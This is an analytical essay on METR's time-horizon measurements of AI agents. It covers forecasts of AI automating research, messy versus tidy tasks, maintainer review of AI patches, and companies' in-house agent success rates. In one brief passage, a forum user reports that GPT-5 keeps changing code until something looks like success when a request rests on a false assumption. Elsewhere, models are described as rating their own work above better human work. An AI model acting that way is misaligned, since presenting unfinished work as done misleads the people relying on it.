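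The hardest part is estimating how much further progress will accelerate. METR found no clear sign that a lack of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's simple version, each two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last, starting at six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those periods never add up to more than a year. The shrinking doublings in AI 2027 follow the same mathematics, with a reduction of 10% instead of 50%, and Rodriguez's version is just as sensitive to the assumption that the shrinking continues.

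### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's study changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Nine months earlier, the team had estimated that the speed-up was far behind the scenario. Progress during the year must explain some of that reversal, but some is probably due to the difficulty of estimating the speed-up.

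All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most aggressive of the forecasters, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

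Their methods no longer start from METR's time horizon:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 gives February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May gives a later date.

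Most of these estimates depend on Anthropic's own data or on METR's reading of it, so they are not independent. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted that timelines should get shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, partly because small changes in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. Naam goes further, arguing that forecasters should stop relying on benchmark extrapolations because companies' in-house records show agents handling much shorter tasks.

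The new forecast of a date in 2027 can be right only if horizons soon grow much faster than they have so far, or if agents can take over AI research with far shorter horizons than Lifland assumed in 2025. Lifland thought then that even a superhuman coder, an easier milestone, would need an 80% horizon of ten years on METR's tasks. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 17.4 hours in April 2026, it will reach about five working months by the end of 2027, and the 80% horizon will reach perhaps five weeks.

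## Do time horizons carry over to messy work and to fields other than software?

A forecaster who reads a date off METR's chart assumes that agents are improving at other work at roughly the same pace. METR's own researchers warned that this might be wrong. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real ones:

- A program scores every task, so the answer has to come in a form that a program can check. This leaves less room for open-ended work and for sensible value judgements.
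- No task involves other agents, so the AI never has to coordinate with anyone, compete, or predict what somebody else will do.
- Few tasks make the agent ration anything scarce.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake the way chess punishes a blunder, partly because such tasks would make human attempts more expensive to collect.
- The surroundings mostly stay as they are unless the agent changes them.

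Witkin cites this list to argue that even the 80% horizons are easy to overinterpret.

### Messiness ratings

To estimate how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no properties that they expected to be common in real work and hard for AI. Some come from the list above, such as an opponent who exploits weak play, or a mistake that permanently lowers the achievable score. Others concern missing information, such as having no easy way to check an answer partway through, or instructions that leave out part of what the work is judged on. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and a task's messiness score is the number of properties it has.

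The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%, and messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not. If that trend held beyond the data, an agent's success rate on a research paper would be 47% to 96% lower than on an average task of the same length. Those figures aren't reliable estimates, but they show how far METR's tasks are from research work.

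Performance improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

This is encouraging, but the "messier half" is still tidy compared with most jobs. Equal gains in percentage points also don't necessarily mean equal growth in time horizon. The researchers chose the properties partly because agents seemed to struggle with them, so the ratings may exaggerate how much messiness hurt the models of that time, and may fit later models less well.

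One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. One HCAST task is to find a fact in a folder of reports. The researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files names like "final", and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the report more often.

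Agents had more consistent trouble when they lacked feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when every test of it was costly. Agents also tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. With an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed at its commands and opened the manual only after an error, even though the instructions gave its location.

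### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores instead of new tests. The researchers fitted the usual curve where results existed for individual tasks or difficulty levels, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, the researchers used the average slope from METR's own suite and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method's answer and always within a factor of two.

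The table shows the results for the best models of early to mid-2025.

| Field | Benchmark | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | METR's suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | Timed attempts at most tasks |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | One researcher's usual times on similar problems |
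| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Times given by two experts per question |
| Contest mathematics | MATH | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | One researcher's timed attempts at 28 questions |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 3 months | Estimated from the exam's time limit |
| Using a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
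| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | not directly comparable | about 20 months | Distance driven at assumed speeds |

Mathematics and science questions gave time horizons similar to METR's for software, and these were also growing exponentially, so METR's result was not an anomaly. But several of these results rely on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, and changing those estimates noticeably changes the trend. A separate estimate for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a doubling time of about five months, but a language model estimated all the human times.

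Time horizons can differ widely between tasks that seem equally easy to people, as computer use shows. When Epoch AI compared people with the best AI systems on OSWorld, people solved about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the AI systems solved a little over 40%. The OSWorld paper had found that more than three quarters of the failures it examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Better tools might fix that, but agents were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking may not be the whole explanation. METR put computer use about two years behind software, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap in horizons, since that is 5.6 doublings, or 22 months at four months per doubling.

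Driving is the clearest case of slow growth. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, using data that Tesla owners reported to a tracking website. Drivers may use the self-driving system only where they trust it, which would make it look better than it is. The slow growth may also be specific to Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but could not get the data to measure it.

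A time horizon makes little sense in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a video's length has little to do with how hard the question is. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

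METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, the comparison leaves out most of the economy, including management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People also tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect AI to acquire soon, which favours fast-moving fields. Since computer use was the only field with very short horizons, the data can't show whether fields that start far behind usually catch up.

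### When people judge the result

In software, researchers can keep the task the same and change only how the result is judged. They can use automatic tests, or they can ask the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which proposed code changes (patches) to accept. A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable because it lacks documentation or nobody else can understand it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, so this success rate is about what the model's one-hour time horizon would predict. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged.

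Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not perform its main function properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. By this estimate, the agent had still saved a good deal of work.

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, scored by automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

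Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. A model's score fell by 24 percentage points on average when maintainers judged its work instead of a program. Some patches were merely badly written, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. METR also calculated time horizons for both kinds of judge:

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
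|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about seven times as long when based on the tests as when based on the maintainers' decisions. It seems safe to say that the gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length, which makes these horizons much less reliable than the ones on METR's chart. METR also appears to have used the maintainers' raw decisions, in which case part of the gap reflects strict reviewers.

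METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

The comparison also depends on whose times are used as the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues gave three models a handful of real problems from METR's code and had the maintainers score the solutions. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these problems as the maintainers did. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One problem required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in an hour and a half, while the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Measured against experienced staff, an agent's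 horizon on such work could be 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's figure. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at the recent rate.

### Tasks that call for judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models AI research tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them.

METR's researchers scored new tests of AI systems that models had designed. News accounts disagree about whether the researchers found any of the designs useful, and Newsroom America reports that they found none. If so, how poorly the models did depends on how many of the researchers' own proposals would pass the same review. Similarly, the rejection of AI patches looks less damning because maintainers also rejected a third of the human ones.

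In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same or similar material when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, since the tasks listed for that evaluation include a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated (METR, 2026). This task is easier to interpret than the first because it has a human result for comparison and doesn't depend on whether METR's staff liked an idea.

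Models that can do a week's worth of programming still did worse than people at judging whether an argument is good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised. But one round of results can't show how fast models are improving.

### A constant lag or slower growth?

This evidence has two possible interpretations. AI may be worse at messy work by a roughly constant factor, so that its time horizon there is shorter but doubles just as often. METR's trend would then still predict progress on messy work, with a delay. Or AI may also improve more slowly at messy work because developers find it hard to train on, in which case the gap would keep growing.

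Forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if o1's horizon of 39 minutes doubled every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add about seven months, while making each doubling take twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

Repeating the calculation with more recent figures means starting from METR's November 2026 horizon of about 40 hours and assuming that the horizon on messy work is seven times shorter, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when maintainers judged its patches.

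| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | One-month horizon (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy work is no harder | 40 hours | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| Constant lag | 5.7 hours | 3.6 months | May 2028 |
| Slower growth | 5.7 hours | 7 months | September 2029 |
| Growth as slow as Tesla's | 5.7 hours | 20 months | end of 2034 |

If horizons on messy tasks stay seven times shorter than those on cleaner tasks, they reach any given length about ten months later. If they double every seven months instead of every 3.6, the gap triples each year, from a factor of seven in November 2026 to about 21 a year later.

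The messiness ratings are the best evidence for a constant lag, since agents improved equally fast on the messier and less messy halves of METR's suite. Computer use also fits this pattern, because its horizons were much shorter but grew at a similar rate. In its 2025 test, METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that these skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower level.

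The main argument for slower growth concerns how developers train agents. A program can score code or mathematics, but it can't score the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Naam argues, based on AI companies' records of their own AI use, that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already growing.

METR's study of maintainers had too little data to settle the question for patches. Scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the patches, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error. The doubling times of the time horizons were also too uncertain to compare.

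Much of the disagreement comes from using "messy" for two different kinds of work. In the first, the agent has few resources, no feedback or changing surroundings, but a program can still score the result. In the second, only a person can judge the result. The evidence for a constant lag comes almost entirely from the first kind, which developers can train on. There is hardly any evidence on whether the lag is constant for the second kind, and the little that exists leans towards slower growth. Many jobs mix both kinds, and an agent that improves slowly at one essential part of a job will still need a person for that part. The slowest skill to improve could therefore largely determine when AI can do the whole job.

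Developers might avoid slow growth on such work by using language models as judges, so that training no longer depends on a program that checks the answer. METR considers it an important open question whether this will succeed, because good enough judges could close much of the gap. Its philosophy task is directly relevant, because a model that rates arguments less well than people do would also reward some wrong arguments in training, and another model trained on its ratings could learn to produce them.

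## How do agents perform on real work inside companies?

Researchers at AI companies give agents tasks all day, so the companies have records of work that wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI published success rates from its records in September and November 2026, and Google published a similar chart in between. At the same success rate, the tasks were far shorter than METR's benchmark would suggest. The benchmark may overstate the agents' abilities, but the companies also count human hours and successes differently, which could explain part of the gap.

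### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers January to July. The sample is whatever members of OpenAI's research organisation asked coding agents to do, including requests from people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified the tasks by whether they had succeeded. OpenAI used estimates of how long a human would need, rather than timed attempts, as a stand-in for difficulty.

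The success rates cover only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably favours the agents, since they tend to do best on work whose result is easy to check. The September figures also count successes in which a person helped. In the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

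| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed more than half the tasks in each band. At the time, METR was measuring a 50% horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's own models.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study, reported by TechRadar in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are single activities.

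| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain part of this spread, if checking on a training run takes a person less time than writing serving code. But agents still did surprisingly badly at some kinds of programming, the field where METR's time horizons are longest. Serving code has to fit a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, and a mistake may only show up under heavy use.

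This spread also makes the overall success rates depend on which tasks people delegate. If researchers moved a tenth of their requests from serving code to monitoring, the average success rate would rise by about five percentage points even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI cautioned that such changes may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

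### A rough in-house horizon

The two October figures are just enough to draw a logistic curve like METR's. The calculation treats every task as if it lay at the geometric midpoint of its band:

- The midpoints are √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours and √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart.
- A success rate of 46% corresponds to log-odds of −0.16, and 35% to −0.62. The slope is therefore 0.46 per doubling.
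- The curve reaches 50% about 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.
- A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. That is another three doublings down, at about 16 minutes.

This is only an illustration, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points. The 50% horizon is fairly stable because it lies close to the data. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. But the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes at 33% and less than 10 minutes at 37%.

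A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about what METR measured for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. By this crude comparison, agents in October 2026 did about as well on OpenAI's own work as the best agents did on METR's tasks a year and a half earlier.

### Naam's comparison

Google published its chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the chart covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google's records and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI result matches the 16 minutes calculated above partly by luck, because Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

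Naam compares these in-house horizons with estimates based on the models' benchmark scores. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles for about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a newer model's score can be converted into an estimated horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's agents, 33 times their in-house horizon, and six hours for Google's, 41 times theirs.

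These predictions are extrapolations, not measurements, but the OpenAI one looks reasonable. Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, the same ratio as for Claude Mythos Preview, it would be about ten hours.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, where forty hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above. About half of the 33-fold gap therefore comes from comparing the horizons at 80%, where neither METR's figures nor the companies' are very precise. An 18-fold gap is still large. At 3.6 months per doubling, it represents 15 months of progress, compared with 18 months for a 33-fold gap.

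Naam concludes that charts based on METR's method are "badly misleading" about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The claim about what AI can do now is easier to test, because researchers have separately measured some of the differences between benchmarks and workplaces.

### Whose hours?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that the agents' results were consistent with task lengths based on the times of contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

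OpenAI's report doesn't specify whether its human time estimates are for a newcomer or a colleague who already knows the code. If they are for a colleague, the nine hours that the benchmarks predict would correspond to between 30 and 105 minutes of that colleague's time, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Familiarity with the code could therefore account for 2.3 to 4.2 of the five doublings between the two figures.

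But the experiment was small, and the 18-fold difference comes from the simple commenting task. A maintainer's advantage is probably smaller on a new research problem, where everyone has to work out what to do. If the classifier's time estimates were for a newcomer, this explanation fails.

Forecasters had expected some gap between benchmark and in-house time horizons, and Lifland's 2025 forecast allowed for a factor of 20. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecasters knew the gap might be large, but calculates that their original scenario overestimates in-house horizons by a factor of more than 100. That factor includes both the gap and the scenario's overestimate of how fast benchmark horizons would grow.

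### What counts as success?

A researcher who gives an agent a task may leave out a detail and supply it when the agent goes wrong. METR's tasks come with full instructions, so agents seldom need that kind of help. In OpenAI's November figures, a task apparently does not count as completed by the agent on its own if the researcher had to supply a missing detail.

The September finding about interventions gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If people had still helped with more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the success rate with help would have been at least 70%, twice the unaided 35%. With the same slope as before, a curve through that point would have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. The gap at 80% would be less than fourfold.

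That calculation is at most suggestive, because it applies to new data a share that came from earlier months and an earlier version of the method. It also counts every kind of help equally, although telling an agent which folder to use is very different from finding the bug for it. Only the first kind of help would make the comparison with METR's tasks fairer.

Stricter standards can also widen the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about seven times shorter when project maintainers, rather than automatic tests, judged AI patches. OpenAI's standard is hard to place between maintainer review and automatic tests because the September report describes looking for tasks with a known outcome, which could mean that the code ran, that a colleague accepted it, or that the researcher moved on.

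Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its staff had done and graded the results by hand against what it would expect of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An average of 82% with no task up to standard suggests the work was mostly right but not good enough to use as it was. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which would make it hard for them to notice what was missing. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the result also depends on whether models are compared with staff or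 contractors.

Epoch AI's test weakens Naam's conversion from index scores to hours. If two models with nearly the same score can differ by 17 points on real tasks, the score leaves out something that matters for those tasks. The test doesn't give a time horizon, though, and a small group's tasks don't represent all office work.

The effect of strict standards and the difference between newcomers and insiders shouldn't simply be multiplied together. In the experiment on METR's code, where the maintainers did the scoring, human familiarity with the code explained the gap without an extra penalty for strict standards. On the open-source patches, strict scoring made a large difference of its own.

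### Impossible requests and changing habits

Some requests at work can't be completed. A researcher may ask for a file that no longer exists, or lose access to the machines halfway through. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records will always include some.

If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39% (the original rates divided by 0.9). The 50% horizon on those tasks would be 3 hours instead of 2.2, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16. This would explain a factor of about 1.6 at 80%, which is worth correcting for but small compared with the factor of 33. Naam's OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment for such problems, so little further correction may be needed.

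Changes in what researchers delegate are harder to quantify. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents more high-level work and longer tasks than before. Longer tasks don't lower the success rates by themselves, because OpenAI compares tasks of similar estimated length. This shift lowers the rates only if researchers also pick harder tasks of the same estimated length, for example by asking for a new design instead of a routine change.

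Researchers could also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Someone who has spent six months watching agents fail at serving code may stop giving them that work, which would raise the success rate. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once, and people who run that many may take less care over each request, which would lower it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by running its newest agents on a saved sample of the tasks from March.

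Despite these explanations, the gap is still real for someone who wants to know how much of an engineer's day an agent can take over, because work in a company consists of experts' hours, unclear requests and colleagues with high standards. But most of these explanations would produce a roughly constant gap, which affects forecasts much less than a growing one.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that it is. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. The figures for March and October allow a rough check. Drawing a curve through the two March success rates in the same way as before gives:

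| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 35% success rate, in-house time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as METR's latest trend, which has a doubling time of 3.6 months. At 50%, they grew somewhat more slowly, so the gap between in-house and benchmark horizons would have widened by about half in seven months. At 80%, they hardly grew, and the gap would have roughly tripled if METR's 80% horizons grew as fast as its 50% horizons.

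The 35% row is closest to the tasks OpenAI reported on. The 80% row is extrapolated entirely from tasks that take people more than ten times as long. Changing each success rate on the longer tasks by two percentage points could make the 80% horizon quadruple between March and October, or fall by more than half. Even the 50% doubling time could be anywhere from three and a half to seven and a half months. Naam had more of OpenAI's data than these two bands, so Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% deserves more weight than the last row of the table.

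The 80% horizon may be growing slowly because some tasks fail for reasons that better models won't always fix, such as unclear requests or broken tools. These failures limit the success rate on short tasks, so the 80% horizon can stay short even while agents improve a great deal on long tasks. This is a problem for employers who need reliable results, but it isn't evidence that agents have stopped getting better at harder work. Companies might also raise the success rate with clearer instructions and more reliable tools.

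Seven months of records from one company aren't enough to establish a trend in the gap, particularly because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. So far, the records are consistent with a large gap that grew modestly at a 50% success rate and perhaps a lot at 80%. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

### What agents add when people work with them

An agent that succeeds reliably only on short tasks can still be useful to someone who checks and corrects its work. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

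What people say they would give up is weak evidence of how much faster they work, as METR found in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

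The result is consistent with the difference between insiders and newcomers. The models of early 2025 could do tasks that take a newcomer about an hour. Developers who knew the code could easily spend longer explaining a task to the model and checking its answer than doing it themselves.

METR's later estimate of a 1.04 to 1.2 times speedup comes from a repeat of this trial with newer models. Some developers declined to take part, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes others who withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI helps most. Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR now considers the method unreliable.

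To address these problems, METR (2026) suggested shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. It also planned to make more use of questionnaires and records such as public code, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already wrote about 4% of changes on the hosting site GitHub.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be much higher than what trials measure. In a questionnaire that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, and saw some reasons to doubt the size of both. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's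 trial found that it slowed developers down. The questionnaire asked different people and these estimates were of value rather than speed, but the trial is still good reason to distrust retrospective estimates like these.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports on a pilot METR ran in November, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

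Because both groups used AI, the pilot measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one, not how much AI helps compared with none. Nobody had to give up AI, which was the main reason developers avoided the earlier trial. A gain of 1.8 times between two models released within the same year is large and hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress no longer helps real users.

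The task suited agents, though, because anyone can time a script. Participants could tell at once whether a change had worked, and an agent could try many changes while the person did something else. OpenAI's figures suggest that progress may carry over less well to other parts of research. In October, its agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. Over the longer period since August 2025, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the capabilities index, only slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, and new methods take time to reach a finished model. But TechRadar also reports that work the agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, and a count of how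 long the agents ran leaves out that time.

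## Does a long time horizon mean that an AI can act without supervision?

An agent with a long time horizon can often finish a well-defined task that would take a person many hours. To act without supervision, it also has to decide what to do when nobody has defined the task, and it needs permission to act on its own. More capable agents don't always get more permission. One company may make a very capable agent ask before every command, while another lets a mediocre agent make purchases on its own.

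Suppose the owner of the web shop asks an agent to keep payments working rather than to fix the double charge. The agent has to choose its own sub-goals, since nobody has told it that customers are paying twice. It has to notice when a repair has broken something else, undo the damage, and remember in the third week why it changed a setting in the first week. Some customers who demand refunds will be lying. A few decisions, such as closing the checkout for an afternoon, belong to the owner, so the agent has to know when to stop and ask.

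METR's tasks test whether an agent notices and fixes its own mistakes, because hardly anyone can write a long program without debugging it. They barely test the other skills an agent needs to act without supervision, and an agent that stops to ask a question gets no answer.

Tests like METR's could even reward a model for pressing on when it should stop and ask. In a forum thread that tdko started about METR's results, a programmer wrote that when a request rested on a false assumption, GPT-5 would keep changing the code until something looked like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would usually stop and ask. The programmer preferred Sonnet's behaviour but expected it to score worse on METR's tests. This is one user's impression, but the reasoning is sound for any test that gives no credit for a good question.

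People still choose most of the goals. At OpenAI, researchers increased their use of agents for every kind of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. The agents' limited ability is probably part of the reason, since TechRadar lists research judgement and planning experiments among the things they still struggle with. Researchers may also prefer to do the planning themselves.

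### How long do people leave agents alone?

The best public data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. For the coding agent Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Turn length is therefore the time the agent runs, not the time a person would need to do the same work.

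The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic looked for signs of growing autonomy in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall came from a rapid influx of new users and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best Claude model of that period. Anthropic warns against comparing a run time directly with a time horizon, so shorter run times don't necessarily mean that people let the agent use only a small part of its ability. Run time can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Anthropic had said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work continuously for 30 hours, while METR measured its time horizon at less than two hours. A commenter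 in tdko's thread pointed out that anyone can make a model work for 30 hours by slowing it down.

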